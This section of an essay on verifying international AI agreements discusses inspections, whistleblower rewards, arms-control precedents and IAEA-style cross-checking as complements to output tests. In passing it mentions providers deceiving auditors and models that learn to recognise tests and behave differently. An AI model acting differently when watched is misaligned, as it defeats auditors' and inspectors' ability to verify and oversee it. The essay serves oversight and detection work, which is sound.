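### Inspectors and insiders

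Output tests are useful only if someone knows that a system exists and can query it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised AI training and data centres, including satellite images, customs data, inspections, whistleblowers and chips that report how their owners use them, but not tests of a model's outputs. A government that trains a model in secret is unlikely to let other countries query it, and even if it did, the tests could detect the forbidden training only after it had happened.

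Inspections can reveal that a company is deceiving its auditors even when the replies it gives them don't show it. Wasil and colleagues describe visits to AI developers in which inspectors interview staff, study documents and possibly review code. If a provider's software handles auditors' requests differently, the evidence should be in that software or in records of its use. Inspectors need permission to enter and enough expertise to know what to look for.

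Employees may already know about the deception. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million after their information helped bring about a $415 million settlement with the bank in 2016. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews with staff, because a determined employer can stop them from contacting the authorities. Whistleblowers are less useful when a model has learned to recognise tests, because its developers may not know about it.

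### What arms control suggests

Arms-control inspectors have long dealt with governments that might cheat. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom treaty members sent to check on each other.

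One proposal for an AI treaty includes continuous monitoring of sources such as electricity use, chip exports and patterns of access to AI services. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, when a member state asked, or when the monitoring detected an anomaly. Output tests would fit best into the continuous monitoring, where an alarm can lead to an inspection without proof of a violation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want some alarms to trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, states can demand a "challenge inspection" of a state they suspect, but they tend not to when the suspect has a powerful ally. With an automatic rule, no government has to make the accusation. However, the alarm would need a very low false positive rate. Even at a rate of 0.1%, daily tests of 200 unchanged endpoints would produce about 73 unnecessary inspections a year.

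The historical evidence is limited. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it counted the mechanisms negotiators agreed to in treaties without measuring which ones caught cheats. Inspecting AI would also differ from inspecting weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or one that designs cyberattacks, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do. Chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need continual revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

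Nuclear inspectors also don't rely on a single source. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency compares what governments declare with what its own inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports and scientific papers. Krawec attributes much of the agency's effectiveness to this cross-checking.

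Output tests could play a similar role if providers had to declare every model update. Neither the declarations nor the tests would be conclusive alone, because a provider could leave out an update and outputs can change for innocent reasons. But if outputs change on a day with no declared update, inspectors have a specific discrepancy to investigate and know which day's records to request.
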